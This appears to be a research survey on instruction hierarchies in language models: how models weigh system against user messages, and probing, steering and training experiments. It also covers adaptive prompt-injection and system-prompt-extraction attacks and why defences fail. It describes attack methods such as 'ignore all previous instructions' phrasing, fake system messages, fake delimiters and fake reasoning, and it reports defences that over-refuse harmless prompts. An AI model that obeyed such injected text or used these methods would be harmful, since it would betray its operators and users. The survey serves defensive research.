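Suppose that a system message asks for every answer in JSON, a structured data format, and the user then asks for plain prose. The user isn't attacking the system, but no single reply can satisfy both instructions. OpenAI trains its models to follow the higher-ranked instruction in a conflict, here the system message, so they should answer in JSON. In most of the open models that researchers have studied closely, though, the outcome depends on the system marker as well as the order of the instructions, the boundaries between messages, the wording and the model's tendencies. Some models follow an instruction less often when it is moved into the system message. The strongest recent models follow the system message nearly every time.

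### What the system message adds

How often a model follows the system message over a conflicting user message is a poor measure of the system message's authority, because the model can do so without using the role marker. A model with a strong habit of writing prose will obey every system message that asks for prose, and a model that favours whichever instruction comes first will obey most system messages, since they come first.

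*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that corrects for both. It has 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as JSON or prose, English or Spanish, and bulleted or numbered lists. A program checks which instruction a reply follows. Each pair runs in both directions, so each instruction comes from the system half the time. The researchers first gave the models single instructions, from the system or the user, to confirm that the models could follow them. They then put one instruction in the system message and the conflicting one in the user's message. As a control, they put both in the user's message. With 50 tasks, and 25 combinations of wording for the conflicts, this came to 114,800 prompts per model.

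Their main measure, the System Authority Delta, compares the conflict with the control:

System Authority Delta = S − F

S is the share of replies that follow the system instruction when the user contradicts it. F is the share that follow the same instruction when it comes first in a user message containing both. Suppose a model follows the instruction in 80 of 200 replies when it comes first in the user message, so F is 0.40. When the instruction moves to the system message, the model follows it in 50 of 200 replies, so S is 0.25. The delta, S − F, is −0.15, so the move made the instruction weaker. If another model follows the instruction 70% of the time in both positions, its delta is 0 and the system message has added nothing, even though an S of 0.70 might look fairly obedient by itself.

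| Model | System Authority Delta | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | System message adds authority |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | System message adds authority |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | System message adds authority |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | Little effect |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | Little effect |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | System message reduces authority |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | System message reduces authority |
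| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | System message reduces authority |

All eight models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when nothing contradicted them. When system and user instructions conflicted, the rate of following the system instruction ranged from 10% to 96%, so the differences come from how the models handle the conflict, not from their ability to write JSON or Spanish.

Gemma-3-27B provides a check on the measure. Its chat template has no system role and pastes the system text into the user's turn, so no role marker separates the two, and the delta is close to zero.

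Within the Gemma 4 family, the delta grows with model size, from −0.03 in the smallest model to +0.19 and then +0.45 in the largest. These results don't establish that scale increases obedience, because the two Llama models differ about ninefold in size and have almost the same delta. Google may also have trained the three Gemma models differently.

Wording also affected compliance with the system message. When the user message said to ignore all previous instructions, the Llama models followed the system message in at most 2% of replies, while Gemma-4-31B remained highly compliant under every wording. Stating in the system message that it had absolute priority raised compliance by 0.27 on gpt-oss-20b but hardly at all on Llama-3.1-8B. If the role marker had hard semantics, the system message would take priority whether or not it said so.

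### Role, order and message boundaries

The System Authority Delta still combines two changes, because moving an instruction out of the user's message both changes its role and puts it in a separate message. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested these changes separately in *Position, Role or Label?*. They used 1,080 scenarios from agent work, such as choosing a tool or naming a file, and 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. Running the Qwen models with reasoning on and off gave 26 configurations and about 1.89 million replies.

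When two conflicting lines shared one message, models followed the first line in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When Laddha and colleagues split the same lines over two messages with the same role, the first line's share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points. Starting a new message can therefore greatly weaken the earlier instruction even when the role stays the same. The negative deltas of Qwen2.5-7B and the Llamas might reflect this split rather than the system marker, though Laddha and colleagues did not test those three models. The positive deltas are more convincing evidence of the marker's effect. On gpt-oss-20b, the split reduced the first line's share by 23 points, yet the system message still had a positive effect in the benchmark of Balp-Straffon and colleagues.

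Laddha and colleagues also compared roles directly by placing the same policy line, labelled as the operator's, at the start of the conversation in either the system message (the developer message on gpt-oss) or a user message. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the policy was weaker in the system message than in the user message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points. No configuration showed this drop in formatting tasks, and on gpt-oss the developer message helped by 11 to 14 points.

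The difference probably arises because all three chat formats put tool definitions in the system or developer message. In tool tasks, the policy therefore shared its message with those definitions, whereas the formatting tasks had no such tools. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of having tool definitions in the same message. Either way, the marker's effect depends on what else the prompt contains, as it would if its semantics were soft.

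The model families also differed widely. When the policy came first in the system message and a later line conflicted with it, Qwen 3 followed the policy in 6 to 17% of the replies that followed one of the two instructions, Qwen 3.5 in 12 to 42%, and the two gpt-oss models in 63 and 76%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on the instruction hierarchy, which probably explains much of its lead. The gpt-oss figures fall to 35 and 51% when all usable replies are counted, including those that followed neither instruction.

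### Chief executives, experts and majorities

Training text contains many signals of authority that people used long before chat templates existed. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such signals work better than role markers. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as English versus French, or at least 300 words versus fewer than 50. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met a single requirement 75 to 91% of the time. When the user contradicted the system message, the models followed the system message in only 10 to 46% of replies on average.

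For three of the models, the researchers then put both requirements in one user message and attributed them to a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked source. The pairs of sources were a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, and a majority and a minority of experts. The table gives the share of replies that followed the higher-ranked source, counting only replies that satisfied exactly one requirement.

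| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social framing influences models more than the system and user roles do. The evidence is good for the majority framing but weaker than the table suggests for the other two. Each requirement was attributed to the higher-ranked source equally often and in both orders, so a model that ignored the framing would score 50%. Qwen scored only 54% for the CEO, and Claude sided with the intern about twice as often as with the CEO. The first column has no such baseline, because the system message always came first and was a separate message. Part of the gap between the columns may therefore come from order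 and message boundaries.

The models' habits influenced which requirement they followed. With no source attached to either requirement, all six models tended to use lowercase rather than capitals, write more sentences rather than fewer, and leave out certain keywords rather than include them. In the 2025 version of the study, Geng and colleagues added an explicit rule about which requirement should prevail. The rule worked about as well in the user's message as in the system message, so the models responded to its content and hardly to the role it came from.

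### Reading the winner before the reply begins

Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only 10% of conflicts. To test whether the network's activations predict which conflicts those will be, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used equal numbers of conflicts where the model went on to follow the system and where it went on to follow the user. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier given only surface features (the pair of instructions, the two wordings and the direction) reached 0.80.

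The researchers expected some such signal and consider the 17-point gap over the surface classifier the interesting part. Some of that gap may still come from simple habits, such as writing prose no matter who asks for it. Under that habit, the winner depends on the pair and the direction together. The classifier cannot represent this because it adds up a separate effect for each feature, but an activation easily can.

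The researchers repeated the analysis on two other models, where the best scores were 0.951 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.930 on gpt-oss-20b. The Qwen score came from the last token of the reply and the gpt-oss score from the first, so the probes may have been detecting an answer the model had already begun.

These outcome probes are trained to predict the reply, which may depend very little on the role marker, whereas the role probes of the previous section are trained to recover the marker itself, which is fixed before the network runs. For example, a model might always write prose if either the system or the user requests it. Its activations must register the request for prose. If they also register where the request came from, a probe could perfectly predict which side wins, even though the system marker has no authority in that model.

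At the other extreme, a model that enforced the hierarchy would always follow the system instruction. Nobody could train an outcome probe on it, because there would be no examples of it following the user instead. High probe accuracy on Llama is therefore evidence that the instruction it follows in a conflict is predictable, which could be due to a rule, a habit or a mixture of the two.

The probe predicts a win for the user when the user is about to win, so it does not support the idea that the network represents the system's priority and then fails to act on it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggest that idea when they describe the hierarchy as a process that can be readable inside the model "even when it loses at the output layer". Probes trained on one category of conflict, such as formatting, averaged 0.50 on other categories in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.68 and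 0.65 within the same category. This also counts against a general representation of authority, since probes should have transferred better if the network computed a single quantity for "the system prevails".

### Steering toward the system

To find out whether this signal also helps to cause the outcome, the researchers changed the activations while Llama-3.1-8B was writing. Steering replaces an activation h with

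h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction of length 1 and α sets the strength. They used four of the 41 conflicts in both directions, with 768 replies per setting, and counted only coherent replies. This precaution was necessary, because one setting appeared to raise compliance while 98.3% of its replies were repetition loops.

Without steering, the model followed the system instruction in 13.2% of these replies. The researchers trained a separate probe at layer 12 for each of the four conflicts, averaged the probe directions, and steered the model with the average. Compliance rose to 39.5% at strength 5 and peaked at 53.0% at strength 7. The single-conflict directions reached only 11% to 26% at strength 5. The direction that best separated the outcomes at that layer raised compliance to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition.

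An invented example shows how a probe can accurately predict which instruction wins but be poor at changing the outcome. Suppose coordinate A drives the choice, and its average differs by 2 between system wins and user wins, with a standard deviation of 2. Coordinate B is a by-product that nothing later uses. Its average differs by only 0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.01, so it predicts the winner far more reliably. When the coordinates are independent, the researchers' most accurate probe divides each difference by the variance, which gives A a weight of 2/4 = 0.5 and B a weight of 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000. Adding the probe's direction to the activation therefore changes almost nothing but B.

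The rise to 0.530 shows that activations along the averaged direction affect which instruction the model follows. It is less clear that the direction represents the system's authority. With lists and opening words, steering worked whichever option the system asked for. With JSON, compliance reached 0.85 when the system asked for prose but stayed at the floor when it asked for JSON. With tense, it reached 0.95 when the system asked for the present but stayed at the floor when it asked for the past. In those two conflicts, the vector may simply have pushed the model toward prose and away from the past tense. The present-tense score is also somewhat inflated, because the checker mainly counted past-tense verbs and accepted at least one reply that drifted into the future tense.

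### A vector that ignored the roles

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) tried to make the system role as strong as social cues. Zeng trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict which requirement the model would follow, using 120,000 prompts based on those of Geng and colleagues. The probes for the three social framings used similar directions, but the probes for system-user conflicts used almost entirely different ones. The model therefore does not seem to use a shared measure of authority for system markers and social cues such as a majority of experts.

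Zeng also estimated how much each requirement contributed, through attention, to the model's first output token. The system's requirement contributed at least as much as the user's in 6.5% of prompts, while the majority's contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71%.

Zeng built a steering vector by subtracting the average activation in system-user conflicts from the average in conflicts between a majority and a minority. Adding the vector should have made the model treat the system's requirement more like the majority's. The test question was "What is the capital of China?", with one side asking for fewer than 5 words and the other for more than 30. Stronger steering shortened the reply when the system wanted the short answer, as intended, but also when the user did.

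Zeng interprets the results to mean that the vector strengthened instruction following regardless of role. That is possible, but a vector that only shortened replies would produce the same results, and a random vector of equal length also shortened replies in the first arrangement. The experiment used only one question and one type of requirement, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. It does show that this vector did not favour system instructions over user instructions.

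A later method works much better, but it gets the ranking from outside the network. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), software receives the exact positions of the privileged instruction and the competing one. It finds the attention heads in which the competing instruction contributes more to the next token than the privileged one. It then scales up the privileged instruction's vectors in those heads and scales down the competing instruction's. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with system instructions from 6.8% to 83.5% on the conflicts from *Control Illusion*.

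When Zeng and colleagues reversed the procedure to favour the intern, the share of replies that met the CEO's requirement fell from 42.1% to 14.9%. Llama can evidently follow either side, and the edit gives it a preference that its own processing of the system marker does not. Even with the edit, about one reply in six did not follow the system.

### Newer models

The models in these internal studies are mostly small or old, and newer ones follow system instructions far more often. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) ran 499 system-user conflicts five times on each of 32 model configurations. The user either asked the model to break a system rule or made an ordinary request that would break it. On average, the models followed the system instructions 84.6% of the time. The rate was 98.3% for GPT 5.4, 95.6% for Gemma 4 31B, 93.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B.

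Compliance still depended on a rule's content and wording. Averaged over all configurations, the models kept to a permitted topic in 97.1% of tests but obeyed a ban on all tool calls in only 53.2%. On a shared set of 99 scenarios, adding text to strengthen the rule and tell the model to ignore attempts to override it raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%, and GPT 5.4's compliance from 98.4% to 100%.

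OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an even higher score under harder conditions, in which an automated attacker played the user and tried to override system or developer instructions. The model resisted 99.99% of the time, which means about one attempt in 10,000 succeeded.

Both scores measure the system message as a whole, including its marker, its usual place at the front and its wording. A test to separate these would need to put the same line in the same place under different roles, as Laddha and colleagues do.

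## What does training on role markers teach, and does it survive attack?

Training gives the newest models a strong tendency to obey the higher role, and attackers now overcome it in fewer than 1% of attempts on the best models. But controlled experiments show that networks often learn cues that usually accompany a role, rather than learning the role itself. Attackers who adapt their methods to a defence have also broken many defences that looked almost perfect in fixed tests.

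### How developers train the hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) published the first training recipe and applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces ("write a poem", "use Spanish") and spread the pieces over different roles. They then trained the model to give the reply that the whole request would have produced. For conflicting instructions, they usually trained it to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

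To get such replies for tasks like summarizing a text, the researchers added a system message telling a model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases where the injected instructions worked anyway. Then they removed the message and trained the model on the remaining replies, so that it would learn to ignore injected instructions without a reminder. For web browsing, they trained a second model to write injections that confused the first.

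Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which try to talk a model out of its safety training, improved by more than 30%, even though the hierarchy examples contained no jailbreaks. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues thought powerful attacks would probably still work.

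Preference training uses two replies to the same prompt, one marked as better. In its common form, direct preference optimization, the loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here m is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the better reply than that of the worse one, and β is a constant. When βm is 0 the loss is 0.69, and when βm is 5 it is 0.007. The loss never reaches zero, so training can keep making the worse reply less likely but never excludes it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends this method to five levels of authority, where ten pairs of levels can conflict. It gives more weight to violations near the top.

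Reinforcement learning lets a model write its own replies and rewards the good ones. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, used it to train a model to reason about which instructions take priority. They collected 7,192 tasks in which the system message set a constraint that a program could check, such as using only lowercase letters. Claude rewrote half of the user messages to conflict with the constraint. The model wrote out its reasoning about priority, then earned a reward if its answer met the system message's constraint. The table shows scores on a separate benchmark of conflicting instructions.

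| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 25.1% | 42.9% |
| Written reasoning | 34.8% | 71.1% |
| Reasoning and a reminder of the hierarchy | 46.5% | 91.0% |
| The same, after training | 63.5% | 92.5% |

Training helped the smaller model a lot. The larger one gained most of its 50 points from reasoning and a short reminder in the system message, so it could already apply the hierarchy as a rule stated in words. Random rewards did not improve Qwen3-8B's benchmark score, which suggests that the content of the reward mattered, not just the additional training.

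OpenAI's researchers later put an attacker inside the training process. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, first defined the intended behaviour exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that the i-th role allows, counting down from the system. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message requires JSON, the user asks for Spanish, and a web page contains an instruction to reply in plain prose. B₁ contains all JSON replies, and B₂ contains the JSON replies in Spanish. No reply in B₂ is plain prose, so the web page's instruction has no effect. A model that followed this definition for every input would give its role markers hard semantics.

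During training, an attacker model had a limited number of tries to write a lower-ranked message that made the current version of GPT-5-Mini fail. GPT-5-Mini then trained on that message, so the attacks became harder as it improved. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness to a fixed set of injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%. The researchers also included permitted requests that looked forbidden, to discourage blanket refusal. Without them, the trained model scored 0.61 instead of 0.77 for helpfulness on safety tests.

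### Many rules fit the same examples

Guo and colleagues' definition covers every input, but training can score replies to only finitely many. Two rules that prescribe the same reply to every training example have the same loss on those examples. Which one the network ends up closer to therefore depends on which is easier to learn, given the network's architecture and earlier training.

Consider two rules, "obey the marker" and "distrust text that sounds like an attack".

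| Situation | Obey the marker | Distrust attack wording |
|---|---|---|
| A user says to ignore the system's task | Do the task | Do the task |
| The system message says to ignore one of its own earlier limits | Drop the limit | Keep the limit |
| A web page asks for a private file in ordinary, polite words | Keep the file private | Send the file |

If the training set contains only situations like the first, both rules fit it perfectly. Examples of the other two would eliminate the second rule, but not a rule that obeys the marker except in conversations longer than any in the training set. More examples reduce the number of rules that fit, but never to one, because the rules can still differ on inputs the set leaves out. Networks often generalize well anyway, and this argument doesn't settle whether some setting of the weights could implement the right rule.

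In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-3.5 model on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' recipe and tested it for the second rule. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and the user made such a request. Either the user's message or the end of the system message also contained a sentence telling the model to ignore the constraints. Before training, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. After training, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, respectively.

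The training almost eliminated the effect of the role, shrinking the gap between the two conditions from 26 points to less than one. The test had only 50 samples, and refusal isn't clearly wrong when the system message contradicts itself. Still, the gap should have grown if the model had learned to rely more on the marker.

### Two shortcuts in a controlled study

Wang and colleagues then designed a study whose training data contained no attacks, so learning to recognize attacks could not help. System text was always an instruction and user text was always data. GPT-4 wrote user messages that could be read as either. In one example, the system instruction was to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message was "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply was "Hypothetical", not a discussion of immortality.

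The training set had about 2,300 examples and 50 different system instructions. The researchers obtained the target replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by telling it to treat the user text as data. They then fine-tuned the same model without that instruction, adjusting only the parts that compute attention scores. For the test, the system message instructed the model to check a password. Attacks collected from two online games tried to extract the system message or gain access without the password.

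Before fine-tuning, the model resisted at most 10% of the attacks in each of the four test sets. Afterward, it resisted 90% and 86% in two sets, but only 33% in each of the other two. In one failure, the model carried out a user's request for a grammar check instead of checking the password. The system messages in the training data had contained similar tasks, so the model may have learned to carry out such tasks wherever they appeared.

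To test whether the model followed the roles, the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples. A model that followed the roles would now do the other task, but this model's replies stayed largely the same. It was using the type of task as a substitute for the role. The researchers then added swapped examples to the training data, with replies that followed the new system message. Resistance in the two weak sets rose from 33% to 96% and 72%.

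Wang and colleagues found the second shortcut when they made the system messages more realistic. Many developers begin with general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant" before giving the main instruction. Adding such remarks at the beginning made the retrained model resist far fewer attacks, while adding them after the main instruction did much less harm. In a simplified test where the right answer was always "Yes" or "No", inserting the first few sentences lowered the model's success rate from 100% to below 50%.

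The researchers replaced the remarks with empty filler, in case their meaning had distracted the model. Then they changed only the position numbers, which the network uses to tell how far apart tokens are. In both versions, the further the main instruction was from the beginning, the less the model treated it as an instruction. The model had learned to obey text close to the beginning, even though the system marker still came before the whole message. In the probes of gpt-oss-20b described earlier, text near the beginning also looked more like system text inside the network.

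Adding training examples with remarks before the main instruction reduced this problem too. But this kind of fix works only for shortcuts that someone has already found, and Wang and colleagues expected others to emerge. They suspected the markers are too weak a signal. A marker occupies only a few positions at a boundary, and networks see little text in this format during initial training, but they are very good at recognizing the beginning of a text.

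#### A gap in the position numbers

The researchers tried to strengthen the boundary by adding a fixed gap to the position numbers of everything after the system message. If the system part ends at position 8, the user part normally starts at 9. With a gap of 512, it starts at 521. The order within each part stays the same, but every user token is much further from every system token.

They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with a version that also retrained the embeddings of the tokens around the role names. All three used the original training set, without the swapped examples. The table shows how often each model resisted the attacks.

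| Model and attack set | Ordinary | Retrained markers | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Gandalf summarization | 90% | 93% | 85% |
| Llama, Gandalf ignore | 86% | 89% | 94% |
| Llama, TensorTrust extraction | 33% | 35% | 62% |
| Llama, TensorTrust hijacking | 33% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma, Gandalf summarization | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma, Gandalf ignore | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma, TensorTrust extraction | 70% | 75% | 92% |
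| Gemma, TensorTrust hijacking | 37% | 37% | 50% |

Retraining the markers made little difference. The gap helped considerably against extraction and less against hijacking, and it slightly reduced Llama's resistance in one set. Combined with the swapped examples, the gap also made the models less sensitive to remarks before the main instruction. It had little effect on ordinary password checks, where Llama's accuracy was 96 to 97% with the gap and 98% without it.

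The software assigns the position numbers, so no text can create or remove the gap, which means the gap has exclusive writing in the strict sense. But the network still has to learn what the gap means, and 63% of the hijacking attacks succeeded against Llama with the gap in place. The models tested had 8 and 9 billion parameters and were trained on a small dataset. Larger developers may well have trained away both shortcuts, but they would still need a way to discover further ones.

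### Defences that reject harmless text

A shortcut can also make a model reject text it should accept. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined StruQ, the defence with reserved delimiters, and SecAlign, a successor that uses preference training. The researchers put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and checked whether the model answered both.

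Given two general-knowledge questions, the original Llama-3 refused the second 4% of the time. The version trained with StruQ refused the second 90% of the time and the first only 6% of the time. Its accuracy on the second question was 5%, compared with 62% for the original. With SecAlign, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2% to 90% on the second question and stayed near 1% on the first. StruQ is meant to make a model ignore requests in the data part of a prompt, so these refusals are errors only if both questions came from a trusted source, as the researchers intended.

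They also report that inserting a single word common in attacks into a harmless prompt raised false refusals by up to 50%, and that accuracy fell by up to 40% on topics missing from the defence's training data. Attackers can avoid such words if they know about them, but an ordinary user might write "override" with no way of knowing that it can cause a refusal.

The position results fit those of Wang and colleagues. Their model gave too much authority to early text, while these defences gave too little to late text. A model can easily learn either rule from training data in which the trusted instruction comes first and the attack comes later.

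### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of attacks, many of which predate it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead designed attacks for each of 12 published defences. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. The team used automated methods that revised each attack based on how the last version had done, set no tight limit on computing power, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

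Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. StruQ failed in every case tested. The failure rates of two defences that relied on wording or delimiters in the prompt rose from as little as 1% to above 95%. PIGuard, the most resistant of four separate filters, failed 71% of the time. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

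The automated attacker succeeded against the trained defences mostly by imitating system messages. With StruQ, these fake messages were in the part of the prompt reserved for data, so the delimiters correctly marked them as data, but the model followed them anyway.

Nasr and colleagues note that image recognition models became meaningfully robust only when trained against attacks that were optimized during the training itself. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way, then had 127 paid testers attack both the original and trained versions. The testers could revise their attacks, and those who broke a particular model on a particular task type shared a bounty, usually $510. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original and 11.7% against the trained version, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained version (52 on average, up from 33). When a second copy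 of the trained model checked the replies, the success rate fell to 7.1%.

The same trained model had a perfect score on a fixed set of injections. The testers had different tasks, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the perfect score clearly didn't show that the model obeyed the hierarchy in general. The researchers also kept the model's weights fixed and trained an attacker model against it. The attacker's success rate started low and rose gradually throughout training.

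#### A public competition

The largest of these tests by number of attempts covered models that companies had already released. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. Each participant controlled part of an email, file, web page or other source that an agent was reading. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply.

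Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, and some attacks that caused the harmful action didn't count because they weren't concealed.

Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. It faced about 12,000 attempts, roughly 324 per scenario if they were evenly spread. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the model should have failed in about 80% of scenarios (1 − 0.995³²⁴). Successful attacks were evidently concentrated in certain scenarios, so the 0.5% average understates the risk in some and overstates it in others. For all models, the number of successful attacks grew at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that participants were running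 out of attacks that worked.

Attacks that imitated roles were among the most effective. Attempts that included fake reasoning had the highest success rate, 4.3%, although most of the models had their own reasoning switched off. When the researchers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, fake delimiters and fake user or assistant messages were among the three most effective strategies, each succeeding about 30% of the time. Most of the replayed attacks came from weaker models, so these rates are better evidence about imitation in general than about the strongest models.

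### Could falling rates be enough?

The best argument for training is that its results keep improving. The replayed attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and against the newer Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because participants had developed some of the attacks against the older one.

Anthropic's models show the same trend. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, and in September it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of this kind. Digital Applied (2026), a firm that analysed the June system card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic has since replaced these models with Fable 5.2 and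 Mythos 5.2. The closest figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the rate given earlier of about one success in 10,000 attempts, but that test measured conflicts between user messages and higher-ranked instructions, which may be easier to resist than an injection hidden in a document.

Practical security seldom requires an attack success rate of zero. If an attack succeeds with probability p, brings the attacker a gain G and costs c per attempt, the attacker profits on average only when pG exceeds c. If p falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the gain must be 100 times as large to justify the same cost. Attackers on the web also rarely see the conversation, and a company can watch for repeated attempts and retrain its model on them. For an agent that summarizes articles or sorts a shopping list, current success rates may already be low enough.

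The calculation is less reassuring when attacks are easy to copy. If a million agents read a page with an injected instruction that works once in 10,000 times, about 100 of them will obey it. An attacker can also beat the average success rate by reusing an attack that has already worked. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half succeeded again. A model with an average attack success rate of 0.5% can therefore fail on particular strings more than half the time. One such string could do serious damage if the agent can transfer money or delete a company's files.

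### What a rate of zero shows

Suppose that a model resists every attack in a test. If each attack has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The earlier bound of roughly 1% for 296 test items comes from this formula. After 10,000 failed attempts, the true rate could still be 0.03%. To show that a rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million attempts without a success.

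The assumption that future attacks resemble those in the test fails against an adaptive attacker, who uses each result to choose the next attempt. Suppose an attack consists of nine choices with ten options each, and only one of the billion combinations works. A test of 10,000 random combinations would almost certainly find nothing, and the bound would correctly put the success rate of random attacks below 0.03%. But if the attacker can tell when any single choice is right, perhaps from a slight change in the model's response, 90 attempts are enough to find the working combination.

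Real models give less orderly feedback, but the results for MetaSecAlign show how large the difference can be. Its 2% rate was a reasonable estimate for the fixed set of attacks but provided almost no evidence about attackers who could search.

Testing with adaptive attackers is better, but it changes what counts as an independent trial. If a team makes 5,000 attempts, each informed by the last, those attempts are closer to a single result about what a team of that skill can do with that budget. If 20 such teams worked independently and all failed, the 95% upper bound on the next comparable team's chance of success would be 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. This bound would not apply to a team with more skill, a larger budget or a better model to help it search.

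## Do distributed representations rule out strict rules?

After the embedding look-up, a role marker is one vector among many. That fact supports an argument which, if it were sound, would settle the matter for every trained network at once:

1. A marker affects the network only through a vector.
2. The network adds the effects of that vector to the effects of other tokens, in dimensions that they all share.
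3. Other tokens can outweigh anything whose effect arrives by addition.
4. A marker's meaning is therefore always a matter of degree.

The argument fails at its third step. Other tokens cannot outweigh the marker if there is a limit to what they can add and the marker's contribution exceeds that limit. The argument still shows what a network would need to follow a marker strictly, but there is little sign that ordinary training provides it.

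### Soft constraints and explicit symbols

The dispute dates to the 1980s, when cognitive scientists known as connectionists began to model the mind with neural networks instead of programs that manipulate symbols. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, described each connection in such a network as a soft constraint. A positive connection from unit a to unit b means that if a is active, b should be active too, and the size of the connection gives the strength of that "should". Unlike a hard rule, which has consequences by itself, soft constraints have consequences only as a set, because "any one can be overridden by the others", and adding more of them can reverse an earlier conclusion.

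Smolensky accepted that networks can behave as if they follow strict rules. His main example is a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance goes up. He and a colleague set its connections by hand. Many units each encode one permitted combination of current, voltage and resistance, so no single unit contains Ohm's law. The network searches for the state that best fits all of these combinations. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it provably finds the right answer, as if it contained the laws of physics. Given contradictory information, it satisfies as many constraints as it can, and Smolensky wrote that it "can violate Ohm's Law if it has to."

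He considered this an advantage over symbolic programs, which tend to break down on bad input. It is a weakness in a role marker, because a prompt injection is contradictory information supplied on purpose, and a sensible compromise between the system message and the injected text may be enough for the attack to succeed.

In the same year, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the best-known attack on connectionism, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued that thinking requires symbols with parts, and operations that respond to how the parts are arranged. In their view, the symbols must be explicit but the rules need not be, because engineers can wire a machine's whole program into its circuits. Connectionists often assumed that such theories required explicit rules too. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, the tokenizer and the decoding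 loop clearly work with symbols, because they compare token IDs. The network receives only vectors, and whether it still has anything like a symbol is an empirical question.

### Storing symbols in vectors

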